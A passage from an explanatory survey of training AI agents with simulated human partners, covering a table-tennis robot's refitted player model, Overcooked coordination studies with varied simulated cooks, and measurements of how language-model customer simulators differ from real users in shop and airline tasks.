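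For beginners and intermediate players, this policy did about as well as the refitted one, so the benefit came mostly from the better model of the player, not from the alternation itself. The alternation was still necessary in this experiment, because the better model consisted of hits the player had made against earlier versions of the robot.

Rallies became noticeably shorter after the second and third rounds of training in simulation, and recovered only with more practice on the real table. This may be because the simulator still had the same errors in its physics, so returning to it undid some of the policy's adjustment to the real table. The researchers suggest making the simulated physics more accurate so that each session with the player starts from a better policy.

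The researchers tested whether a very wide range of simulated balls could replace the recordings, using one player and no practice on the real table. Their widest hand-made range included balls approaching at up to 35 metres per second, compared with 7.35 in the fitted range. The policy trained on it did about 40% worse than the policy trained on the nearly final human model. As with the pendulum, training on far more variety than the real system contains gave a mediocre policy. But a moderate hand-made range that overlapped heavily with the fitted one did about as well. An engineer who already has a good idea of how people hit might not need the loop, though a test with one player is weak evidence.

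### When to stop refitting

The team judged whether the loop had converged by how much the human model changed between rounds. The model's sixteen numbers changed a lot from the first round to the second and much less from the second to the third, so the team stopped after three rounds.

This test agreed with the results for four of the five players. The beginners' ball distributions barely changed after the second round, and their rallies stopped getting longer at about the same time. The intermediate players' distributions kept changing, and the robot's policies for them were best after the third round. The exception was the advanced player, whose distribution also settled after the second round, although the robot's refitted policy for that player was best after the first. A stable model of a player's ball speeds and positions doesn't show whether the robot can handle the spin.

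The test is also easier to pass than it sounds. The researchers kept all the old recordings and used only the extreme values, so most ranges can only widen unless the outlier filter removes old hits. New extremes become rarer as a sample grows, even if the player's typical shot is still changing. The robot's policy also changed less in later rounds, with 5,000 updates in simulation compared with at least 30,000 in the first, and a player who faces nearly the same robot again has little reason to play differently. The shrinking change is evidence that this player and this robot had settled into a way of playing together. It doesn't show that the same sixteen numbers would describe the player against a very different robot, or that such a loop must always settle.

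### The players were learning too

Unlike a pendulum, which doesn't learn, a person who spends hours rallying with a robot gets better at it. The player learns where the robot's returns tend to land and which balls it misses, so rallies can grow longer even when the robot's policy stays the same.

Abeyruwan and colleagues tried to keep this out of their comparison. The players tested the policies at the end of training, when they had probably finished most of their learning, and the blind procedure kept them from deliberately favouring one method. These precautions are a reasonable defence of the claim that one policy was better than another, but an incomplete one, because a player might still recognize a policy from its style or have become especially good at playing with one of them.

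A blind test helps less with interpreting the average of 22 hits, which describes robots and people who had practised, most of them with each other. It also can't change whom the human model describes. After three sessions, the recordings contain the habits of someone who knows the robot well, and a visitor to the laboratory would hit different balls. Testing the policies on people who had never seen the robot, and randomizing which policy each person plays first, would show how much of the result holds for new players.

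Players could also inflate the score by being too helpful. An expert can keep a rally going by placing every ball where the robot returns it best, even if the robot has learned only that one shot. The researchers think this wasn't a problem with their non-professional players, but they had asked the players to cooperate as much as possible and to aim every ball at the same quarter of the table.

### When the player wants to win

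An opponent has the opposite incentive, because a shot the robot has never practised can win a point. Google's roboticists took up the competitive game in 2024 and changed the human model to suit it. They replaced the sixteen numbers with a collection of recorded balls, including their spin, and trained on samples from it. This preserved how often each kind of ball occurs and which speeds go with which positions. The first balls in the collection came from games between people. After each round of training in simulation, the robot played people without fine-tuning, and the researchers added the balls from those games to the collection for the next round.

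They also gave the robot a way to adapt during a match. According to *From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the robot had a set of low-level skills, with descriptions of what each could do, and a higher-level controller that chose among them. The controller took account of the opponent's abilities and the statistics of the game so far, so this robot, unlike the cooperative one, kept track of the person it was playing.

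The robot played 29 matches against people it had not played before and won 13. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, and lost to every advanced player. Some of the stronger players discovered that it handled backspin badly and exploited this. Such reactions worked against refitting. A cooperative player moves towards shots the robot can return, which are in the middle of the existing data, but a good opponent looks for shots at the edges of that data. The researchers can add those shots in the next round of data collection, but by then the opponent may have found another weakness.

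Another approach, self-play, needs no fitted model of a human opponent. A policy practises against copies of itself, and the copies supply the difficult balls. Dong and colleagues used self-play for a humanoid robot. They first trained the robot on prescribed balls, then gave two versions the same amount of additional training, one on prescribed balls and the other in rallies against a recent copy of itself. In simulated rallies, the self-play version made more legal returns and placed them more accurately. This result supports the idea behind Google's loop, that balls which arise from play are better practice than balls from a fixed list, and it required no recordings of people. On real hardware, the robot has played complete 11-point games against a recreational player, but this demonstration does not measure how well it copes with people in general.

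Sony AI's robot arm Ace plays at a much higher level. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* states that licensed umpires refereed every match under international rules. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports wins over seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26.

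Players at this level also try to read their opponent, apparently using visible discomfort to choose their shots. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to Ace in December 2025, told Sony AI that she couldn't read its reactions and so couldn't sense which shots it disliked. Ace's project leader, Peter Dürr, said in Futurism's *New AI-Powered Robot Can Destroy Human Champions at Ping Pong* that professionals remain very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and that his team is still working on this.

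Physics also remains a problem. The humanoid in *PACE* (2025) faced a serving machine instead of a person. It hit 29 of 31 balls but successfully returned only 19, a lower rate than in simulation. *PACE* attributes this partly to the difference between the real ankle mechanism and the simulated one. Gao and colleagues also had to correct the ankle on their humanoid.

Other teams still spend long hours at the table with their robots. Beijing Daily's *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026) describes a student team at Tsinghua University that combines simulation with fine-tuning on the real robot. Some members play against it for six or seven hours a day in motion-capture suits. The team feeds the recordings back into training as examples for the robot to imitate, rather than using them to predict what an opponent will do.

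### Why sixteen numbers were enough

Repeated refitting solved the circular problem in the cooperative game, at least for most of the five players. It provided observations that could not have been recorded without a robot, and it took only a few hours per person. Three features of the task kept that time short.

The players wanted the robot to succeed, so even when a new policy changed how they played, they still tried to send balls it could return. A model fitted to one session therefore predicted the next fairly well. The advanced player's topspin shows that such a model can predict poorly even when the player means to help.

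The task was also short. For training, Abeyruwan and colleagues treated each ball and its return as a complete episode, so their model only had to describe single hits. It could ignore how a player's tenth ball depends on the previous nine and still be useful, because a robot that can return any one ball can keep a rally going. In a longer task, where an early mistake makes a person lose patience or trust, the same simplification would leave out an important influence on the person's later behavior.

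The human model was also tiny, with only sixteen limits to estimate, and a two-hour session contains plenty of hits for that. Because a mistake meant little more than a lost ball, the researchers could test an unfinished policy with a person three times. Modeling what someone will say to an assistant involves estimating far more.

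## A cooking game: training with many simulated partners

Refitting a model of one player, as the Google team did for table tennis, takes hours of that player's time. Domain randomization spares robot engineers much of this measuring, and researchers have tried it with people too, training an agent with many simulated partners in the hope that a real person will resemble one of them. Much of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a video game about making soup.

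### Why two cooks need a convention

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version of the game that later experiments build on. Two players cook in a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. A player can move in four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them, for example by picking up an onion.

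The cooking is easy, but the cooks can get in each other's way. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, they walk around a narrow loop. Either direction works equally well if both cooks go the same way, but otherwise they meet head-on and neither can pass. They need a convention, a choice among equally good solutions that only works if both cooks make it.

Self-play gave a humanoid robot good table tennis practice, but it works badly here. Imagine a simpler game in which both cooks pick a direction each round and score 1 if the directions match. An agent that trains with a copy of itself maximizes $J(\pi,\pi)$, the score when both cooks use policy $\pi$, and "always clockwise" already gets a perfect score. If half of all strangers walk counterclockwise, the same policy averages 1/2 with them. Training with a collection of partners $\mathcal P$ changes the objective to

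$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\pi_p\sim\mathcal P}\big[J(\pi,\pi_p)\big].$$

This is the objective of domain randomization, with a partner's policy $\pi_p$ in place of the masses and frictions $\xi$. If the collection contains both kinds of walker, the best policy needs memory. It guesses in the first round, sees which way the partner went and follows from then on. It loses half a point on average over a hundred rounds.

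Carroll and colleagues point out that in a competitive game, an agent prepared for the best possible opponent can only gain when a real opponent plays badly. In a shared task, however, a partner's mistake hurts both players.

### An agent trained with an imitation of people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training with a model of people helps. They recorded pairs of people playing together, about 16 games in each of five kitchens, and used half the recordings to train a neural network to predict a person's next action, a simple kind of imitation called behavior cloning. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this network as its partner, and tested the agent with a second network that imitated the players in the other half.

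The self-play agents did excellently with copies of themselves, but with the test partner they struggled to match even the plain imitation network. Three agents trained together as a small population had the same trouble. The agent trained with an imitation of people did much better.

The researchers then paired 60 people with the agents. The imitation-trained agent outscored both of the other agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapt. In the most cramped kitchen, the self-play agents always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to step aside. The imitation couldn't learn this, so the simulation made the self-play agents look worse than they were with real partners.

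These results leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these participants were testing the agent's limits because they knew it was an AI. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). If they are right, this behavior was an example of reflexivity, and more recordings of people playing with each other would contain little of it.

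### Ninety-six partners and no human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained agents without recordings of people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, they trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Each agent practised only with itself, so one might settle on moving clockwise and another on moving counterclockwise. The team kept three versions of each agent: an untrained one, one that earned about half the final score, and the finished one. This gave them 96 partners with different conventions and levels of skill.

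The final agent, which had memory, then trained with partners drawn at random from this collection. The partners had stopped learning, so the agent had to adapt to them. Strouse and colleagues call the method fictitious co-play. They tested which kinds of variety mattered by counting the soups delivered per game in simulation:

| Collection of training partners | With an imitation of people | With an untrained partner |
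|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Three skill levels, varied network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |

The weaker versions made the largest difference, and varying the partners' skill mattered more than increasing their number. Four agents at three skill levels, twelve partners in all, prepared the final agent better (8.4 soups when paired with the imitation of people) than 32 fully trained agents did. Increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 added almost nothing.

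In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games and, after every two games, said which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population trained together, or an agent trained with an imitation of people. Participants also preferred the co-play agent to all three, though the preference over the imitation-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

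The imitation-trained agent was a rather weak baseline, because its model of people came from half of the five recorded games per kitchen. The experiment shows that a varied population can beat a model fitted to little human data, but it doesn't show that human data are useless. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining human data with a varied population.

These clumsy partners may have helped partly because the human players stood still most of the time. Agents trained only with competent partners had rarely encountered this, whereas the co-play agent had practised with partners that moved badly or not at all.

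### The cook who only wants tomatoes

All 96 partners, whatever their skill, had learned under the same scoring system. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen where this causes a problem. Players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away, so tomato soup takes longer. When the researchers used fictitious co-play there, every partner cooked only onion soup. The final agent learned to do the same, and when a person started a tomato soup, the agent spoiled it by adding onions.

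With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the co-play agent averaged 15.6 points per game. Yu and colleagues' agent, which had trained with partners with varied preferences, averaged 277.9. They also tested it with 60 people, divided among five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that added tomatoes to a person's half-finished tomato soup. When people cooked onions, it scored 340 points against the co-play agent's 344, so preparing for unusual preferences barely lowered its score.

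Partners who do only part of the job cause similar failures. In *PopGen* (2026), some test partners plated and served soup but never fetched an onion. A self-play agent paired with them never fetched one either, so they made no soup. The agent developed in *PopGen* put about five onions per game in the pot.

### No agreed list of parameters

An engineer who randomizes a simulation of a sliding block can take the parameters from the equation of motion. The list may be incomplete, but each parameter is a physical quantity with a plausible range that someone can measure. There is no such equation for cooks. Random starting points give partners different conventions, and unfinished training gives them different levels of skill, but neither procedure produces a partner who avoids onions. The method of generating partners therefore determines which people the agent is ready for. The same is true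 of the written personas that developers use to vary simulated users.

Yu and colleagues tried to write a list for tastes. Each simulated partner has a hidden reward

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\phi(s,a_1,a_2)^{\top}w$$

where $s$ is the state of the kitchen, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two players' actions, $\phi$ records events such as picking up a tomato, and the weights $w$ determine how much the partner likes or dislikes each event. The researchers draw many sets of weights at random, train a partner for each, and keep the partners that behave differently from one another.

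Yu and colleagues prove that any human policy that depends only on the current state of the game is a best response under some hidden reward. This guarantees little, because a reward of zero for everything makes every policy equally good. A suitable reward therefore always exists, but the proof doesn't show which rewards real people have. They call the space of all possible rewards "intractably large" and narrow it by hand-picking the events that the reward depends on, which requires knowledge of the game. Their proof also doesn't cover a person who gives up on tomatoes after the agent has spoiled two soups, because that person's choice depends on what happened earlier.

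A model can also learn from data how partners differ. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained such a model on the play of simulated partners or of people. It represents each partner as a point in an abstract space, and points between known partners produce new partners. Agents trained with partners from this model did better with real people than agents trained directly with simulated populations or with a single imitation of people. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a second program that searches this space for partners the agent handles badly. Because the space contains only cooperative partners, the search can't select one that sabotages the game. Their agent outperformed five earlier methods in live games with new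 people.

When the differences between partners are learned from data, the lack of a list of those differences can be partly fixed with more effort, since recording more people would reveal more tastes and habits. But the learned space of strategies still depends on whom the researchers recorded and whom those people were playing with. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which also includes a test with people, limits its claim to new partners "in a similar strategy space".

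An earlier study with 25 people gives a rough idea of how well a population's conventions describe human play. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) trained an agent with partners chosen for their different conventions. In 2,349 of 5,000 situations from the agent's games with people in Coordination Ring, a single convention fitted with a probability above 50%. In the rest, people may have been doing something else, or several conventions may have led to the same move. The agent still scored higher with these people than an expert human partner did, so it didn't need a close match at every step.

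### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if an agent had to cope with arbitrary kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent practised only with itself, but in kitchens from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ different ones. Keeping out of the other cook's way helps in nearly all of them, but a rule like "always go clockwise" is useless in a kitchen without a loop.

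Agents trained by fictitious co-play in a single kitchen scored zero in 100 new kitchens. Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with agents in two standard kitchens. Their agent had never seen either kitchen, but it outscored a fictitious co-play agent that had trained there. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds random actions to one partner's behaviour and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. People still rated it a better partner than E3T and collided with it less often. Jha and colleagues think adapting to people who play inefficiently may have lowered its score.

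Training in varied kitchens doesn't fully replace training with varied partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, first used a simpler game in which two players must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, an agent trained only with varied positions scored about half as much as one also trained with varied partners. They then tested the combined method in Overcooked, where 73 people each played one game with each of six agents. The combined method had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable.

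This agent also had memory, and it learned to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on the partner's move. From the agent's internal state, the researchers could estimate how well trained a simulated partner was. When the partners were people, the same estimate loosely matched how much experience with the game they reported. OpenAI's robot hand had similarly inferred the size of a block. The cooking agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a weak partner, it put its onion in the pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

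Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the partners in each training collection differed. For $N$ partners, the measure is

$$D=\mathbb E_s\Big[H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}H\big(\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)$ gives partner $j$'s probabilities for the six actions in state $s$, $\bar\pi$ is the average over all partners, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. $D$ is zero if all partners behave alike. In Coordination Ring, it was 0.245 for the combined method's partners and 0.456 for a collection made by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh's method. In both kitchens where people played, the combined method had the least varied partners of the four collections measured, yet it worked best. Its varied kitchens and its prediction task probably account for much of this. Still, a high $D$ shows only that partners differ from one another, and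 they can do that without resembling people.

### What made people easier to cover here

In several separate studies, agents trained with broad populations of simulated partners transferred to people, even though nobody had a correct list of human traits. This is a serious objection to the idea that domain randomization can't work for people. OpenAI's robot hand didn't need an exact simulator of itself either. The gap has narrowed but not closed. In a study with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, and attributed this to people's varying experience with the game.

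The game made the transfer easier because both players earn the same points. Strouse and colleagues also paid participants ten cents for every dish served, so simulated partners trained to serve soup had roughly the same aim as the people they stood in for. The tomato kitchen and the 41 discarded games show what can happen when people have a different aim.

The small number of actions also helps. Whatever their reasons, a person can only take one of six actions in a kitchen that both players can see, and even an untrained network reaches many of the resulting situations. Random text, by contrast, would almost never contain a plausible complaint about a late parcel.

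Most mistakes waste only a few seconds. Two cooks who block each other can step back and try again, so the agent can make mistakes while it learns what its partner is like. This roughly satisfies Chen and colleagues' condition that no mistake is final.

Their guarantee also requires the system to stay the same throughout an episode. In games of a minute or so, people have little time to tire, lose patience or change their habits, though some learn to work around the agent. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested an agent with simulated partners that changed mid-game, which breaks this condition. A version of the agent that was overconfident about its first partner's strategy failed to adjust to the new one, and its score dropped in the second half.

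## Customer service: 31 simulated customers compared with 451 people

A person in the cooking game has six possible moves, but a customer typing to an online shop can write anything, so an engineer measuring the gap between simulated and real customers must decide what to measure. Real customers also differ from one another, so the simulation has to be compared with a population rather than with one customer.

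### A shop with one right answer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer, following a written instruction that the agent can't see. The agent chats with the customer, looks things up in a database, and changes orders or bookings there, and it must follow a written company policy. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks whether the agent's messages contained the required facts. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise.

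One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes only if it records the return of the bottle, makes no other change, and mentions both 54.04 and 41.64.

Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until it allowed only one outcome, because a customer who hadn't decided how to pay might leave the database in a different state each time. This makes the scoring objective. But every customer arrives knowing exactly what they want, so the test can measure differences in how people pursue a goal but not differences in their goals.

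For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave the instructions to 451 adults in the United States, recruited in three separate groups that each covered all 165 tasks. Participants played the customer in a chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2, then filled in a survey about it. The same agent also served 31 language models playing the customer. Because the agent and the tasks stayed the same, differences between the conversations came from the customers or from chance.

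### Six scores and their average

The team summarizes how closely a simulated customer resembles people in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- Communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages.
- Information pattern, such as how much the customer reveals at the start.
- Clarification, which covers expressions of doubt or certainty, questions and pushback.
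- Reaction to errors, which covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
- Outcome calibration, or whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulated customer as with people.
- Evaluation, or whether the model's survey answers match people's.

The first four scores are averages over individual behaviours. If a behaviour has the value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, its score is the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap:

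$$\mathrm{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of $100\times 2\times 15.3/(49.0+15.3)=47.6$. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 6.7. The formula depends on the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger, so a simulated customer that used polite words in 4.8% of turns would also score 47.6, even though it would be less polite than people.

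For outcome calibration, the team sorted the $N$ tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared success rates within each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\mathrm{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\mathrm{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks at level $b$, and the two $\hat p$ are the agent's success rates with the simulated customer and with people. The index includes this expected calibration error as $100\times(1-\mathrm{ECE})$. The evaluation score applies the same conversion to the average difference in survey answers.

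| Score | Between groups of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Evaluation | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

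Different groups of people don't match each other perfectly, so 92.7 is a fairer target than 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest with 76.0 and fell short most in communication style. None of the four specialized models, including the fine-tuned simulator UserLM-8B, scored above 67.2.

More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. This is some evidence against waiting for stronger models to close the gap. The index measures only how closely simulated customers resemble real people, not whether closer resemblance trains better assistants.

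### Customers who make the agent's job easy

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed a name and a postcode, then a user ID when that failed, and later wasn't sure which order the purifier was in. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, took three turns. It answered the same questions in full sentences, confirmed the order number and the refund method together, and thanked the agent.

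In an airline task, the agent had the wrong reservation. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologized but told the agent to add three bags to that booking, even though the agent had just pointed out that it was for a different trip.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in planning tasks. It compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users tended to ask for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts.

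Cooperative customers make the agent look better. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. Its success rate was lower with all four specialized simulators than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complex instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A simulator can therefore bring the agent's success rate closer to its rate with people without behaving more like a person.

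The 63.6% isn't a pure measure of realism either. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on 18 of the shop tasks, with an agent built on GPT-4o. They examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the customer solely responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Real customers also misunderstand and leave things out, but these participants were working from a script. Someone paid to ask for a cheaper office chair can misread the instructions in a way that someone exchanging their own chair would not. Some of the gap may therefore come from role-playing, and more role-played conversations wouldn't show how much.

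Participants also often disagreed with the automatic score. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passed. Some of this disagreement is over the definition of success, because a participant could count a correct refusal as a success.

The Carnegie Mellon team also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had role-played or answered the survey carelessly. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including six that a researcher had judged acceptable. The filter was probably necessary, but it may have removed some of the impatient and uncooperative behaviour that simulated customers lack.

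### Telling the model to act more like a person

The team used what it knew about how the simulated customers differed from people to revise the prompt for one of them, GPT-5-mini. The new prompt asked the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. The team tested the new prompt on 50 tasks.

| Behaviour | People | Standard prompt | Revised prompt |
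|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with polite words | 11.0% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

The first two behaviours became more like people's. Uncertainty had been about as common as in people and became twice as common, and emotional words became rarer even though the simulated customers were prompted to show frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Most of the drop came from the score for reactions to errors, which fell from 73.6 to 50.1, and from the calibration error, which rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

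The formula exaggerates the first of these. When emotional turns fall from 1.3% to 0.7%, a difference of six turns in a thousand, the score for that behaviour drops from 100 to 70. The calibration error avoids this problem because it compares success rates directly, but it is noisy because the 50 tasks are spread over five levels.

More generally, correcting one behaviour can spoil another because no equation relates a prompt to the conversation it produces. An engineer can use a pendulum's equation of motion to calculate the effect of changing its mass or length, but can't calculate the effect of telling a simulated customer to hold back information. That instruction gives the agent more to ask about, which lengthens the conversation and creates more occasions for doubt, complaint or a change of plan.

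Counting how often a behaviour occurs also doesn't show when it occurs. People tend to sound unsure when they don't know something, such as an order number. GPT-4o, playing a customer with clear instructions to exchange a luggage set, wrote that it was crossing its fingers and might be cursed with bad luck. A prompt could reduce such remarks to the human rate and still leave them in the wrong places. The researchers describe their test as a small first experiment that doesn't rule out better prompts.

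### A prompt that helps one group and hurts another

The participants at Carnegie Mellon all lived in the United States; 89% reported English as their primary language, and 66% were White. The index compares each simulated customer with averages over these people, so it can't show whether the simulator resembles some of them more closely than others.

To find this out, Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most of their groups and had each person complete four tasks. In the United States, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the White speakers and 39.4% with the Black speakers. Among people aged 55 or over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although this age group included only 22 Black speakers. The overall difference remained after they adjusted for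 age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They also tested younger people in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and success rates didn't differ significantly between the three countries.

The two American groups wrote similar messages by the usual measures, averaging 12.6 and 12.4 words per turn and using polite words in 19.1% and 19.7% of turns. A simulated customer could match both groups on these measures without revealing that the agent serves one of them much worse. The agent was GPT-4o, an old model, so the difference in service may be larger or smaller with current agents.

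Seshadri and colleagues also changed the simulated customer's prompt in two ways. In one version, they told it to use polite words sparingly. In the other, they gave it a name and a city from one country, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The table shows each group's calibration error in percentage points and how much each version changed it. A minus sign means the error fell, so the simulated customer became a better guide to that group.

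| Group | Error with the standard prompt | Change with less politeness | Change with a local name and city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 11.7 | +2.4 | not tested |
| African American Vernacular English | 20.3 | −4.9 | not tested |
| India | 18.9 | −6.2 | −7.9 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | −4.2 | +8.6 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Making the simulated customer less polite brought it closer to three groups and further from two. Some of these changes may be noise, since there were only 18 tasks with five simulated runs of each. When the researchers changed the politeness, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Still, the results don't support the idea that adding a nationality to a prompt produces a typical customer from that country.

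### Five hundred kinds of behaviour

Comparing groups requires knowing in advance which groups matter. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, instead identified the differences from records of real conversations. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Using a summary of what the user wanted in each one, they had 24 simulators pursue the same goals in new conversations.

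A language model then described how each user behaved, for example how they made requests, supplied background and responded to the assistant, while leaving out the topic. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. Let $P(c)$ be the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones. The distance between the two distributions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

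$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\frac12\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. It is zero if the shares are equal. It rises when the simulator leaves out behaviour that is common among people, which Mehri and colleagues call low recall, and when it invents behaviour that people rarely show, which they call low precision.

Matching each real conversation with a similar one by another real user gave a distance of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing, which is about as small as the distance could reasonably get. The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a distance of 0.246. The best for writing, UserLM-8B, had a distance of 0.411, and that figure may be too low because its developers had trained it on conversations from WildChat. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce terse, businesslike users who gave orders, and it invented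 users who offered many greetings, farewells and thanks.

The simulators also resembled one another. The distance between two simulators was below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons, much less than the distance from any simulator to people. Using many language models as customers therefore adds less variety than one would expect from their number. Similarly, 32 cooks trained only to a high standard had prepared an agent poorly for people. Mixing simulators that behave differently helps a little. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together reached 0.226 for coding, while mixing two similar models gave a worse result than using the better one alone.

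Part of the measured gap may come from the difference between assistants, since the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they use. The comparison between real users doesn't correct for this, because both groups had talked to ChatGPT. Mehri and colleagues also used only English conversations, and WildChat's users probably included unusually many software developers.

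A simulator's rank depends heavily on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at imitating coders, came 27th of 31 on the User-Sim Index. HumanLM-opinion came last on that index but almost tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for coding. The two tests differ in their tasks, prompts and measures, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. A developer can't assume that the most realistic simulator on one test will also do well on another.

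A simulator could match the distributions perfectly and still be wrong about individuals. For example, if half of a shop's customers are terse and half want refunds, a simulator could get both proportions right but have the wrong people asking for refunds. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing measures catch such mistakes. They planted ten faults in simulated users, including a changed goal, missing constraints and a readiness to accept broken work. Three earlier sets of measures each caught only five or six, and the combined scores even favoured the users who accepted broken work. The team's own measures, which also check each simulated user against the person it represents, caught all ten, but the team had chosen the faults itself.

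### Identifying a population

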